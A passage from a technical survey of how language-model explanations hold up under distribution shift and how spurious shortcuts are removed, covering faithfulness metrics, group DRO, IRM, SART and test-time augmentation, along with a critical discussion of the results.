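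These four models are also weak by current standards. The best of them reached 63% accuracy on VitaminC, one of the fact-checking datasets, while published systems had already reached 91%.

#### Comparing the two training sets

With 128 examples per label, OLMo trained on e-SNLI had an F1 of 86 on e-SNLI's own test set and 54 on average across the nine new datasets with three labels. OLMo trained on e-FEVER went from 69 on its own test set to 59 on the same nine. (A separate comparison in the paper gives lower scores for the models' own test sets, 83 and 59, but the order is the same.)

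The size of a drop depends on the difficulty of both test sets as well as on the shift between them. The e-FEVER model scored 85 on e-SNLI's test set, far above its score on its own test set and almost as high as the model trained on e-SNLI, so the e-FEVER test set is harder. The drops alone therefore don't show that e-FEVER teaches a model to generalize and e-SNLI doesn't. Comparing the two models on the same data is safer, and on the nine new datasets the e-FEVER model was ahead by about 6 points.

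Several differences between the training sets could explain this advantage. The average input is 118 words long in e-FEVER and 38 in e-SNLI, and many of the new datasets have long premises. Four of the nine are also fact-checking datasets, like e-FEVER, so they are closer to what a model trained on it has seen.

#### What the raters thought

For the human ratings, the researchers chose 13 models and one dataset from each of the three tasks. They took the first 15 correctly labelled examples per label from each model, which gave 1,560 explanations. Three people from a pool of 468 rated each explanation. They saw both texts, the correct label and the explanation, and judged on a scale from 0 ("no") to 1 ("yes") whether the explanation justified the label.

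The average score was 0.66 for NLI, 0.62 for fact-checking and 0.57 for summaries. Raters complained most often that an explanation was trivial because it only repeated one of the texts. Twelve of the 13 models scored between 0.59 and 0.68, and the amount of training data made little difference among them. OLMo scored 0.63 after training on only 16 examples per label.

The exception was OLMo trained on all of e-SNLI, which scored 0.408. One example claimed that Guns N' Roses is an American hard rock band, and the evidence contained nearly the same statement. The model correctly predicted "entailment" but then generated the explanation "Guns is hard to form a hard hard hard hard." For a long news article about a hospital's finances, it again predicted the right label and generated an equally garbled explanation. For a short pair about a man performing a large jump, which resembles the captions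 in e-SNLI, its explanation was a normal sentence.

Yang and colleagues suggest catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys abilities a model already had. This is plausible given the amount of training. Training on the full set took ten passes through roughly half a million pairs, or about 5 million single-example steps, compared with about 19,000 for a version trained on 128 examples per label. But T5 trained on the same full set scored 0.68, and OLMo trained on all of e-FEVER scored 0.66, so the amount of training alone cannot be the cause. T5's earlier training on NLI may have protected it, and e-FEVER's longer texts may have preserved OLMo's ability to handle long inputs. The study did not test these possibilities.

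### How far to trust the explanation scores

The human ratings cover only correctly labelled examples, so they exclude explanations of wrong labels. Wrong labels are common on these datasets, and their explanations matter most to a user who might be misled. Telling raters the correct label may also have made them more generous, since they did not have to work out which label the explanation supported.

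Individual ratings were noisy too. For the pair about the large jump, three models gave the same explanation, "the relevant information about the claim is lacking in the context." Different groups of raters gave it average scores of 0.89, 0.78 and 0.22. Missing information is a reason for "neutral", not "contradiction", so the lowest score seems the fairest. Averages over many explanations are more reliable, but small differences between models still mean little.

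A different problem with the Acceptability score is that the researchers always computed it against the correct label, even when the model had chosen another one. An explanation that argues well for the model's wrong label then gets a low score because the label is wrong. This weakens their conclusion that accurate models tend to explain better, which they drew from finding that models with better labels also had higher Acceptability.

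Suppose explanations score 0.5 when the model's label is correct and 0.1 when it is wrong. A model with 80% accuracy then averages 0.42 and one with 60% accuracy averages 0.34, even though neither explains its own labels better. Part of the reported link between accuracy and explanation scores therefore results from how the scores are measured. A user also cannot rely on a low score to spot a wrong label, because computing the score requires knowing the correct label.

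Acceptability also agreed only moderately with the raters. Its rank correlation with their scores was 0.484, while the best of the three other automatic measures in the study reached 0.387. The ratings were noisy, so even a perfect measure would have fallen well short of 1. This check used only correctly labelled examples, so it doesn't show how Acceptability behaves on incorrectly labelled ones.

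The Acceptability score may itself suffer from distribution shift, because the model behind it was trained on SNLI's short captions. The average human rating was 13% lower on the summary dataset than on the NLI dataset, while Acceptability fell by more than half, from 0.44 to 0.20. Acceptability also seems to exaggerate the benefit of training on e-SNLI. On the three datasets that people rated, T5 scored 0.52 after training on all of e-SNLI and 0.31 after training on all of e-FEVER, but the raters scored the two almost equally, at 0.68 and 0.65. The decline across tasks in the larger table is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

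### Measuring faithfulness by deleting words

For the deletion tests on extractive rationales described earlier, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two formulas. Let x be the input, ŷ the label the model predicts for it, R the selected words and x∖R the input without them:

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x∖R)

sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | R)

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a model gives "neutral" a probability of 0.90 on the swing pair, and the rationale consists of "mother" and "daughter". If the probability falls to 0.45 when these words are removed and to 0.80 when only these words are kept, comprehensiveness is 0.45 and sufficiency is 0.10.

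Many methods give every word an importance score instead of selecting a fixed set. To evaluate these methods, DeYoung and colleagues delete or keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They report the same averages for words ranked at random as a baseline.

Words that people consider important can fail such a test. In one of their datasets, the task is to determine what effect a medical treatment had, according to an article about a clinical trial. A rather weak model's attention weights identified the expert-marked passages far better than chance. Yet deleting the words with the most attention changed the model's confidence no more than deleting random words, so the rationale was plausible but apparently unfaithful.

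### Scores that rise in a new domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, expected both measures to get worse on unfamiliar text. They trained BERT to classify the sentiment of reviews from one source and tested it on that source and two others. Their six datasets were film reviews from SST and IMDB, Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of digital music, groceries and musical instruments. This gave 12 combinations with different training and test sources.

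They rescaled the measures so that higher is better for both. Let d(t) be the fall in the probability of the predicted label when the model receives only the text t instead of the whole input, with any rise counted as zero. If ∅ is a blank input, the rescaled measures amount to

normalized comprehensiveness = d(x∖R) / d(∅)

normalized sufficiency = 1 − d(R) / d(∅)

If the model in the swing example gives "neutral" a probability of 0.40 on a blank input, d(∅) is 0.50. Normalized comprehensiveness is then 0.45/0.50, or 0.9, and normalized sufficiency is 1 − 0.10/0.50, or 0.8.

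The table compares random words with two of the five methods for finding important words. DeepLift compares the model's internal activity with its activity on a blank input, and scaled attention combines attention weights with the model's sensitivity to them.

| Trained on → tested on | Label F1 | Sufficiency: random | Sufficiency: DeepLift | Sufficiency: scaled attention | Comprehensiveness: random | Comprehensiveness: DeepLift | Comprehensiveness: scaled attention |
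|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp → Yelp | 96.9 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Yelp → SST | 86.8 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 88.6 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Instruments → instruments | 71.5 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Instruments → music | 61.3 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Instruments → groceries | 68.2 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

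When the model trained on Yelp was tested on SST, its labels got worse but every explanation score in the table rose. Sufficiency for scaled attention rose from 0.32 to 0.45, but this doesn't show that its explanations became more faithful, because the score for random words rose even more, from 0.23 to 0.41. The advantage of scaled attention over random words therefore shrank from 0.09 to 0.04. On IMDB, the advantage grew to 0.16 instead. For the model trained on instruments, DeepLift had better comprehensiveness than random words on instruments but slightly worse on music and groceries.

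Scaled attention had higher sufficiency outside the training domain than within it in seven of the 12 combinations, and higher comprehensiveness in seven. The comprehensiveness of random words rose in ten. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend reporting random words alongside every method and trusting a method only if it outperforms them. Scaled attention did so in all 12 combinations.

The rescaling may partly explain the rises. If a model is less confident on unfamiliar text, d(∅) is smaller, so the same fall in probability produces a higher score. A fall of 0.15 gives a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.3 when d(∅) is 0.50, but 0.5 when d(∅) is 0.30. Random words are a useful comparison because their scores are rescaled in the same way.

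The same study also tested two models whose classifier receives only the words selected by a separate component. HardKuma showed no statistically significant difference in label F1 from a comparable full-text model in 9 of the 12 combinations. The same was true of FRESH in 5 of the 12, and only with the better methods of scoring words.

With only five training runs per model, a difference can be large without being statistically significant, so these counts do not prove that selection is harmless. Some losses were substantial. For example, when both models were trained on Yelp and tested on IMDB, HardKuma scored 73.3 and the full-text model scored 84.5. HardKuma's selection patterns also carried over to new domains. It kept 57% of the words in SST's short sentences when trained on SST, but only 14% when trained on Yelp's longer reviews.

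### Deleting words makes unusual inputs

Both measures depend on how a model responds to text with words missing, which may not have appeared in its training data. In a new domain, the test text therefore differs from the training data both in its subject matter and in its missing words.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a model that classifies the sentiment of single words. To test how important a word is, a researcher replaces it with a special mask symbol and measures how much the model's confidence falls. The input is now only the mask, which the model never saw while learning the task, so its response depends largely on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights. The fall in confidence therefore reflects both what the model has learned about the word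 and how it happens to respond to an unfamiliar input.

They tested five ways of removing words, including deleting them, masking them and setting the model to ignore them. When they removed the same randomly chosen words from film reviews, replacing the words with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing them with the mask symbol.

Their remedy, counterfactual training, adds a second copy of each training example with most of its words removed and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points and raised it on incomplete ones by up to 23 points. The researchers searched for good rationales by trying many random sets of words and keeping the best. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of the rationales they found fell from 56 to 32 points after counterfactual training. With an ordinary model, the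 search could more easily find deletions that happened to disrupt its predictions, and these looked like good explanations.

Counterfactual training produces a different model, so it cannot test the explanations of one already in use. It could also encourage shortcuts. For example, if an SNLI pair keeps its label "contradiction" when "sleeping" is the only word left, the model can fit the example only by learning to associate that word with the label.

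#### Free-text explanations and text generators

Deletion tests can also mislead when explanations are free text. The classifier in *NILE* receives explanations as part of its input, so the researchers could remove or exchange them. They compared two versions on SNLI, one of which had trained on extra examples that paired inputs with the wrong explanations. When they kept the explanations and removed the premise and hypothesis, the version without the extra training got 69% of labels right and the other got 46%. Judged by sufficiency, the labels of the version without the extra training depended more on its explanations.

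The researchers then replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different pair. The accuracy of the version without the extra training fell only from 92% to 88%, so it had hardly used what the explanations said, a weakness that removing text had not revealed. It probably recognized the typical form of an explanation for each label. The accuracy of the version with the extra training fell from 91% to 35%, about chance.

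Models that generate text face similar difficulties. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, point out that a sentence with words missing may lie outside a language model's training data, and that this alone can change the next word the model generates. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) adds that faithfulness measures can disagree about which explanation is best and do not suit explanations written in sentences.

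### Evidence on current models

Apart from work on reward models, which score other models' responses, there is little direct evidence about current models' explanations in new domains. Two recent studies address closely related questions but do not answer this one.

*Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) had four language models write explanations for e-SNLI and for HealthFC, a dataset of health claims. The researchers then gave the explanations to classifiers as additional input. Human explanations generally helped the classifiers more, especially on e-SNLI. The study compares the two domains but does not measure what happens when a model trained on one is applied to the other.

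*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) includes a test of whether irrelevant explanations disrupt a model. The questions stay the same, but the examples in the prompt carry explanations from a different dataset, such as a commonsense question with an explanation written for an e-SNLI pair. The test does not measure the quality of the explanations a model writes about unfamiliar texts.

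Such a test is also harder to design than it was for T5 and OLMo. Yang and colleagues avoided models such as GPT-4 partly because their training data are not public, so outsiders can't be sure that a dataset is new to the models. Testing on texts written after a model's training data were collected would reduce this problem. Raters would also need to judge explanations of wrong labels, preferably before learning which label is right.

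## Removing shortcuts without human explanations

Making a shortcut uninformative during training can stop a model from relying on it. In the two-cue example, the shortcut fails on a tenth of the training examples. If each of these gets nine times the weight of any other example, the shortcut is right in half of the weighted data. The best predictor then uses only the real cue, which is 80% reliable everywhere.

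| Best predictor for | Accuracy on the training distribution | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 90% | 50% |
| Reweighted training data | 80% | 80% |

The reweighted predictor gains 30 points in deployment but loses 10 on the training distribution. If the shortcut had still worked in deployment, reweighting would only have hurt performance.

Reweighting also requires knowing which examples the shortcut fails on. Other methods need different information and change the training data, the training objective or the finished model's predictions.

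### Editing the training data

People can also write new examples in which the shortcut fails. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), people revised the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs so that a different label applied. In the earlier pair, a girl is under a blanket in a car, and the hypothesis is "The girl is sleeping." An editor could change the premise so that she is snoring, which would make the pair an entailment, or so that she is waving at a passing truck, which would make it a contradiction. The word "sleeping" would then occur with all three labels.

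The table shows label accuracy after training on original pairs or on a mixture of original and revised ones.

| Training pairs | Original test pairs | Revised test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 64.3% |

Training on the mixture worked slightly better on revised pairs than training on 60 times as many original pairs. The mixture also made the hypothesis alone less informative about the label. A network that saw only hypotheses labeled 69% of SNLI's test set correctly after ordinary training, but 44% after training on the mixture.

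The editors don't need to know which shortcuts a dataset contains, because anything they leave unchanged will appear with more than one label. But their own habits can create new shortcuts, and the revised test pairs came from the same kind of editing as the revised training pairs. Part of the 12-point gain may therefore reflect familiarity with that editing. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) also objects that minimal edits are simplistic. It used looser, generated rewrites of sentiment data, which in some settings improved classifiers more than hand-edited examples did. These experiments tested only predicted labels, not rationales.

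#### Finding the shortcuts automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use language models to look for shortcuts and to test whether a classifier relies on them. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code, such as a check for "never" or "no" in the hypothesis.
2. A program runs the code on labelled data and keeps patterns that are linked to a label in two separate parts of the data.
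3. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second model checks the result. The researchers then measure how much the classifier's probability for the linked label falls.
4. The code sorts the training examples into groups by pattern and label, so that existing methods can balance the groups.

On MultiNLI, the method reduced 625 proposed patterns to ten. Removing an overlap of more than two words lowered BERT's probability of "entailment" by 15 points on average. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered its probability of "contradiction" by 8 points. According to this test, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, relied on six.

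The rewriting step helps separate shortcuts from real cues, which Gardner and colleagues' statistical test could not do. In film reviews, words such as "excellent" were strongly linked to positive labels, but removing them changed BERT's predictions by less than one point on average. The rewritten reviews had to stay positive, so their new wording still supported the label. Removing a shortcut brings in no such substitute, because the correct label never depended on the shortcut.

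One negative result is less convincing. The pattern with the strongest link to a label pairs "always" or a similar word in the premise with "never" or a similar word in the hypothesis. It failed the test for both models, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as evidence that a strong correlation need not affect a model. But removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation words did. The test used only 27 examples for this pattern, compared with 421 for negation, so it may have been too small to detect a real effect.

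To reduce BERT's reliance on the patterns, the most successful method on HANS combined BERT's predictions during training with those of a small model that saw only the patterns. BERT then had less to gain from learning them. The method also gave more weight to examples with rare combinations of pattern and label. BERT's accuracy on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, although results varied considerably across three training runs. RoBERTa's rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. Accuracy on SNLI hardly changed for either model.

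On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the best method was instead to retrain only BERT's last layer on balanced groups. This raised accuracy in the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study reached 70.1% with groups that people labelled by hand.

The user doesn't have to name a shortcut in advance, but the method can find only patterns that a line of code can check. It may miss shortcuts based on topic or writing style. A human reviewer also found that 5 of 50 accepted NLI rewrites had changed the correct label at least slightly. When several patterns occur together, a rewrite removes them all, so part of the effect measured for one pattern may come from another. The experiments covered classifiers that output labels without rationales.

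### Minimizing the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a model can do badly on a rare group without much penalty. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g E_(x,y)∼P_g [ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, P_g for the distribution of examples in group g, and ℓ for the loss on one example. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high.

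In the two-cue example, suppose one group contains the examples where the shortcut is right and the other contains the examples where it is wrong. A model that follows the shortcut is 100% accurate in the first group and 0% accurate in the second. A model that follows the real cue is 80% accurate in both. No model can exceed 80% in both groups, because its average accuracy would then be higher than that of the best predictor for the equally weighted data.

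Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on MultiNLI, where negation words often accompany contradiction. They divided the examples into six groups by label and by whether a negation word was present. The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. The table shows BERT's accuracy when the researchers stopped training at the point of highest worst-group accuracy on separate validation data.

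| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal weight for each group | 81.2% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Equal weights worked well on two image datasets but not here. The researchers suggest that equal weights overemphasized the rarest group at the expense of the others. Real training is therefore less predictable than the two-cue example, where we can calculate the best predictor exactly.

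Early stopping was also essential. When BERT trained until it fitted nearly every example, group DRO reached only 66.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 65.7% for ordinary training. The training loss was close to zero in every group, so the two objectives no longer differed much. On the image datasets, a strong penalty on large parameters also kept the loss from falling that low.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not for new inputs. Someone must therefore know the shortcut and be able to detect it. A model can still learn another shortcut that works equally well in all the groups. Sagawa and colleagues evaluated only the predicted labels, not rationales.

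### Finding cues that work in every environment

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses training data from several environments, such as different sources or periods, in which the shortcut's reliability varies, so no one has to name the shortcut. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of cow pictures, 80% of which have green pastures in one country and 90% in another. The difference is a clue that the background is not what makes an animal a cow.

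The method looks for features Φ of the input for which one predictor w is optimal in every environment:

min_(Φ,w) Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin_w̄ R_e(w̄∘Φ) for every e

R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means that w predicts from the features Φ. Suppose the two-cue training data come from two equally large sources, and the shortcut is right 95% of the time in one and 85% in the other. A model that uses only the shortcut should be 95% confident in the first source and 85% confident in the second, so no single predictor is optimal in both. The real cue justifies 80% confidence everywhere, so it satisfies the condition. This works only if the loss rewards accurate probabilities, because the best label to predict from the shortcut is the same in both sources.

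Solving this problem exactly is difficult, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

min_Φ Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Φ is the whole model, w is a number that multiplies its output, and λ sets the penalty's strength. If slightly larger or smaller outputs would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient is not zero and the penalty applies. A model that follows the shortcut with 90% confidence is underconfident in the first source and overconfident in the second, so the penalty applies in both.

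Minimizing the worst source's loss would not have solved this problem. In any mixture of the two sources, the shortcut is between 85% and 95% reliable, which makes it more reliable than the real cue. Group DRO succeeded earlier because we had grouped the examples by whether the shortcut was right, and some mixtures of those groups make the shortcut useless. IRM instead uses the difference in the shortcut's reliability between sources.

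Arjovsky and colleagues proved that an IRM solution carries over to new environments in a linear setting, but their proof requires more training environments as the representation gets larger. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks. Randomly splitting one dataset does not produce useful environments, because the shortcut is equally reliable in every part. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a later variant that learns how to divide the data but needs additional information about each example.

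IRM also assumes, as *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) states, that some representation of the input has the same average relation to the label in every environment. Human labels can violate this assumption. If one group of annotators presumes that an adult beside a swing is the child's parent and another does not, the correct reading of the swing pair differs between the groups. IRM could then discard a cue that both groups consider relevant. The original IRM experiments measured predictions, not rationales, but researchers have since used invariance to choose the words in extractive rationales.

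### Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training (SART), a method that searches during training for examples that teach the model shortcuts. SART requires no group labels or separate environments, but it does need a validation set in which the shortcut does not determine the answer.

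For every training example s, the method computes a gradient g_s, which determines how the example changes the model's parameters. It compares this with g_V, the average gradient on the validation set:

A(s) = cos(g_s, g_V)

A positive value means that learning from the example should also improve performance on the validation set, and a negative value means that it should make it worse. A second measure, R(s), is the share of the gradient's size that comes from the answer tokens, as opposed to the reasoning tokens before them. The two measures give a ShortcutScore and a training weight:

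S(s) = α · max(0, τ_A − A(s)) + β · max(0, R(s) − τ_R)

w(s) = exp(−λS(s))

The main experiments used α = β = 1, τ_A = 0.3, τ_R = 0.5 and λ = 3. An example with an alignment of −0.1 and an answer share of 0.7 has a score of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so its weight is about 0.17. An example with an alignment of at least 0.3 and an answer share of at most 0.5 keeps its full weight.

The method also changes the direction of the gradients. If the answer share is above 0.5, it halves the part that comes from the answer tokens. Some methods described earlier do the reverse and give the final label more weight. If the alignment is below 0.3, SART removes the part of the gradient that lies along the validation gradient:

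g′_s = g_s − (g_s · g_V / ‖g_V‖²) g_V

This makes sense when the alignment is negative, because the part it removes would worsen validation performance. But as printed, the rule also applies to alignments between 0 and 0.3, where it removes the part that would help.

#### Results on three artificial tasks

The researchers trained a small model, with 3.2 million parameters, on three artificial tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first was at least 5. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for 6 and 2, for example. Of the 2,000 training examples for each task, 70% followed the shortcut rule and 30% followed the true rule. The 500 validation examples and 1,000 test examples all followed the true rule.

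The table shows average results for the three tasks. The last column covers test examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Training method | Accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| Group DRO | 73.5% | 36.0% |
| IRM | 73.3% | 34.4% |
| Removing examples that harm validation performance | 76.0% | 47.7% |
| SART, reweighting only | 75.2% | 40.1% |
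| SART, changing gradients only | 73.5% | 40.5% |
| SART, both | 92.5% | 87.9% |

Group DRO and IRM helped mainly on the arithmetic task. On the other two tasks, they raised accuracy by only about two or three points where the shortcut failed. This comparison may understate group DRO's benefit, because the paper describes 40 passes through the data with light regularization, and Sagawa and colleagues found that the method needs early stopping or strong regularization.

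SART's large advantage also has several possible explanations. Its validation set is a quarter the size of the training set and free of the shortcut's influence, but no baseline was trained directly on those examples. The task description also suggests that the shortcut rule determined many of the training labels. If so, some labels were wrong under the true rule, and SART may partly have been detecting those errors. The paper, however, presents SART as a remedy for examples that are usually labelled correctly.

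The paper's search over settings reports 87.6% and 74.2%, which are lower than the figures in the main results for what appears to be the same configuration. The paper does not explain the difference.

Cao and colleagues also report a "reasoning consistency" of 85.5% for SART and 55.9% for ordinary training, but do not define the measure. The measure equals label accuracy for every method they list on the arithmetic task. These figures are therefore not good evidence that the model's written reasoning improved.

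### Averaging predictions over edited inputs

If the model has already finished training, its user can edit the input instead. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, make one copy of the input for each possible value of the shortcut and average the model's predictions:

f(x) = Σ_s w_s(x) · M(x_s)

Here x_s is the input with the shortcut set to s, M(x_s) is the model's probability of label 1 for x_s, and the weights w_s(x) sum to 1. If the weights do not depend on the shortcut's original value, the result does not depend on it either.

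#### The best weights

The researchers assume that the shortcut and the relevant content are independent among inputs with the same label, as in the two-cue example. They also assume that the model has learned the correct probabilities for its training data. Under these assumptions, they prove that the best weight for a shortcut value is its probability in training given the relevant content c:

w_s(x) = P_train(s | c)

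With these weights, the average becomes

Σ_s P_train(s | c) · P_train(y = 1 | c, s) = P_train(y = 1 | c)

which is the probability of the label given only the relevant content. No other predictor whose expected loss is unaffected by changes in the shortcut's relation to the label has a lower loss.

Suppose the real cue in the two-cue example points to label 1. The model gives label 1 a probability of 97% if the shortcut agrees and 31% if it disagrees. In training, the shortcut agreed with the real cue 74% of the time, so the best average is 0.74 × 97% + 0.26 × 31%, or 80%, which equals the reliability of the real cue. Weighting the two cases equally would give 64%, which leads to the same label but with too little confidence.

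The 74% agreement between the cues depends on how reliable the shortcut was in training. If the shortcut had been right 60% of the time instead of 90%, the cues would have agreed on 56% of inputs. A user who has only the finished model and some unlabelled inputs generally cannot work out how reliable the shortcut was.

Under the same assumptions, averaging with fixed weights, such as equal ones, still ranks inputs in the same order as the best predictor, because changing the shortcut shifts the model's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by the same amount for every input. This guarantees the best possible AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input with label 1 gets a higher score than one with label 0. However, the averaged probabilities may be inaccurate, and a threshold of 50% may not give the best labels.

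#### Estimating the weights

A language model also assigns a probability to the text of each edited copy. Matton and colleagues propose scaling these probabilities to add up to 1 and using them as weights. These weights are the best ones if the model's text probabilities match the training distribution and the copies' probabilities differ only because of the shortcut. An awkward edit violates the second condition because it makes a copy less probable for an unrelated reason.

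Before using these weights, their procedure, Select-CTTA, runs three tests on a batch of unlabelled inputs:

- **Shortcut strength:** changing the shortcut must shift the log-odds by at least 0.5 on average. Otherwise the weights hardly matter.
- **Weight collapse:** the median weight of any one shortcut value must not exceed 0.8, because a consistently high weight may reflect poor edits.
- **Alignment:** copies with the shortcut value linked to label 1 must tend to get more weight when the rest of the text also points to label 1. The rank correlation must be at least 0.5.

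If any test fails, the procedure uses equal weights. Passing all three does not prove that the estimated weights are right.

#### Results when the shortcut reverses

The experiments used six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and the shortcut was an added sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. In the other, they decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut was the person's gender.

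The researchers trained the models on data in which one shortcut value accompanied one label 95% of the time, then tested them with that relation reversed, removed or unchanged. The table shows average AUROC after training on all the tokens in each example, where guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows results for models trained on data where the shortcut was uninformative.

| Task and test data | Unedited input | Select-CTTA | Balanced training |
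|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, reversed | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Mathematics, no relation | 0.563 | 0.725 | 0.703 |
| Mathematics, unchanged | 0.961 | 0.725 | 0.707 |
| Occupation, reversed | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, no relation | 0.747 | 0.924 | 0.949 |
| Occupation, unchanged | 0.988 | 0.921 | 0.958 |

As in the two-cue example, removing the shortcut helped when its relation to the label changed and hurt when it did not. The effect on labels was weaker than the mathematics AUROC suggests. On the reversed data, accuracy rose from 5.9% to 59.7%, which is still not far above guessing. On occupations, it rose from 29.2% to 84.8%.

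When training covered only the label token, the text probabilities were less useful, and Select-CTTA always selected equal weights. Its AUROC on the reversed mathematics data was then 0.676, compared with 0.791 for balanced training. For models without this additional training, editing raised mathematics accuracy from 27.8% to 56.5%, but occupations accuracy only from 66.9% to 69.2%.

Users of the method must know the shortcut and all its possible values, and be able to change it without changing anything relevant. Changing an added opinion is easy, but removing a person's gender from a biography required a language model and several checks. Estimating the weights also requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. The models answered with a single letter, so the study measured no rationales.

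### Why a corrected label can come with a poor rationale

If a model writes the label before the explanation, changing the training data or objective for labels can correct its answers without teaching it what reasons to give. For example, a model that no longer associates "sleeping" with contradiction might correctly answer "neutral" for the girl in the car but still write, "Not all girls are sleeping." This imitates the form of a neutral explanation, but a careful annotator would not give it as a reason because it ignores what the premise says about the girl.

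Having the model write its rationale before the label does not remove the problem. Training can teach the model to get the right label from the input even when its rationale is bad. The label may also be right because the model has switched to another shortcut, which its rationale is no more likely to mention than the first one.

Averaging predictions across versions of an input creates a different problem, because the final label does not come from any single version. Suppose a user adds "I think this solution is incorrect" to a correct proof. The model might criticize a step in that version and defend the same step in a version with the opposite opinion. If the average favours "correct", the rationale for the user's version would contradict the label. A new rationale, generated after the label was chosen, would have played no part in choosing it.

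To test whether removing a shortcut improves a model's rationales, researchers could ask people to rate rationales the model wrote before and after the removal. They should include inputs that both versions label correctly, because higher ratings on those inputs could not come from better labels. They could also change only the shortcut in each input and check whether the rationale changes when the label stays the same.

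## Choosing the words that justify a label

To tie a label to its rationale, one component can select words from the text and a second can predict the label from those words alone. The selected words are an extractive rationale, and any shortcut behind the label should appear among them. This can fail, however, because the choice of words can itself reveal the label.

### An extractor and a predictor

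*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced this design and tested it on reviews from a beer website. Reviewers on the site give separate ratings for a beer's appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste. In one example, a reviewer gave five stars for appearance, and the rationale should be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

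The extractor reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of selection. During training, the computer draws a selection at random from these probabilities and passes only those words to the predictor. Let z_t be 1 if the selection includes word t and 0 if it does not. For a review x with rating y, the cost of a selection z is

cost(z, x, y) = ‖f(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ_t z_t + λ₂ Σ_t |z_t − z_(t−1)|

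where f(z, x) is the predictor's rating. The first term is the prediction error. The second adds a charge for every selected word, and the third adds one whenever a selected stretch starts or stops, which favours phrases over scattered words. Training adjusts both components to lower the average cost. Nobody tells the extractor which words are the right ones.

People had marked which aspect each sentence describes in about 1,000 reviews. When the extractor selected 7% to 14% of the words, 96% of the words it chose for appearance came from sentences about appearance. The figures for smell and palate were 95% and 80%. A model that ranked words by attention did worse on all three, at 81%, 88% and 65%.

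However, Lei's group had weakened the most obvious shortcut beforehand. People who like a beer's smell usually like its taste too, so ratings of different aspects are strongly correlated. For each aspect, the researchers trained on a subset of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the correlation was weaker. Most later methods are designed to work without this step.

### The mutual information criterion

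If the predictor makes the best possible use of the selected words, training for accuracy means finding the words that carry the most information about the label. This is the maximum mutual information criterion:

max_Z I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z), with a limit on the length of Z

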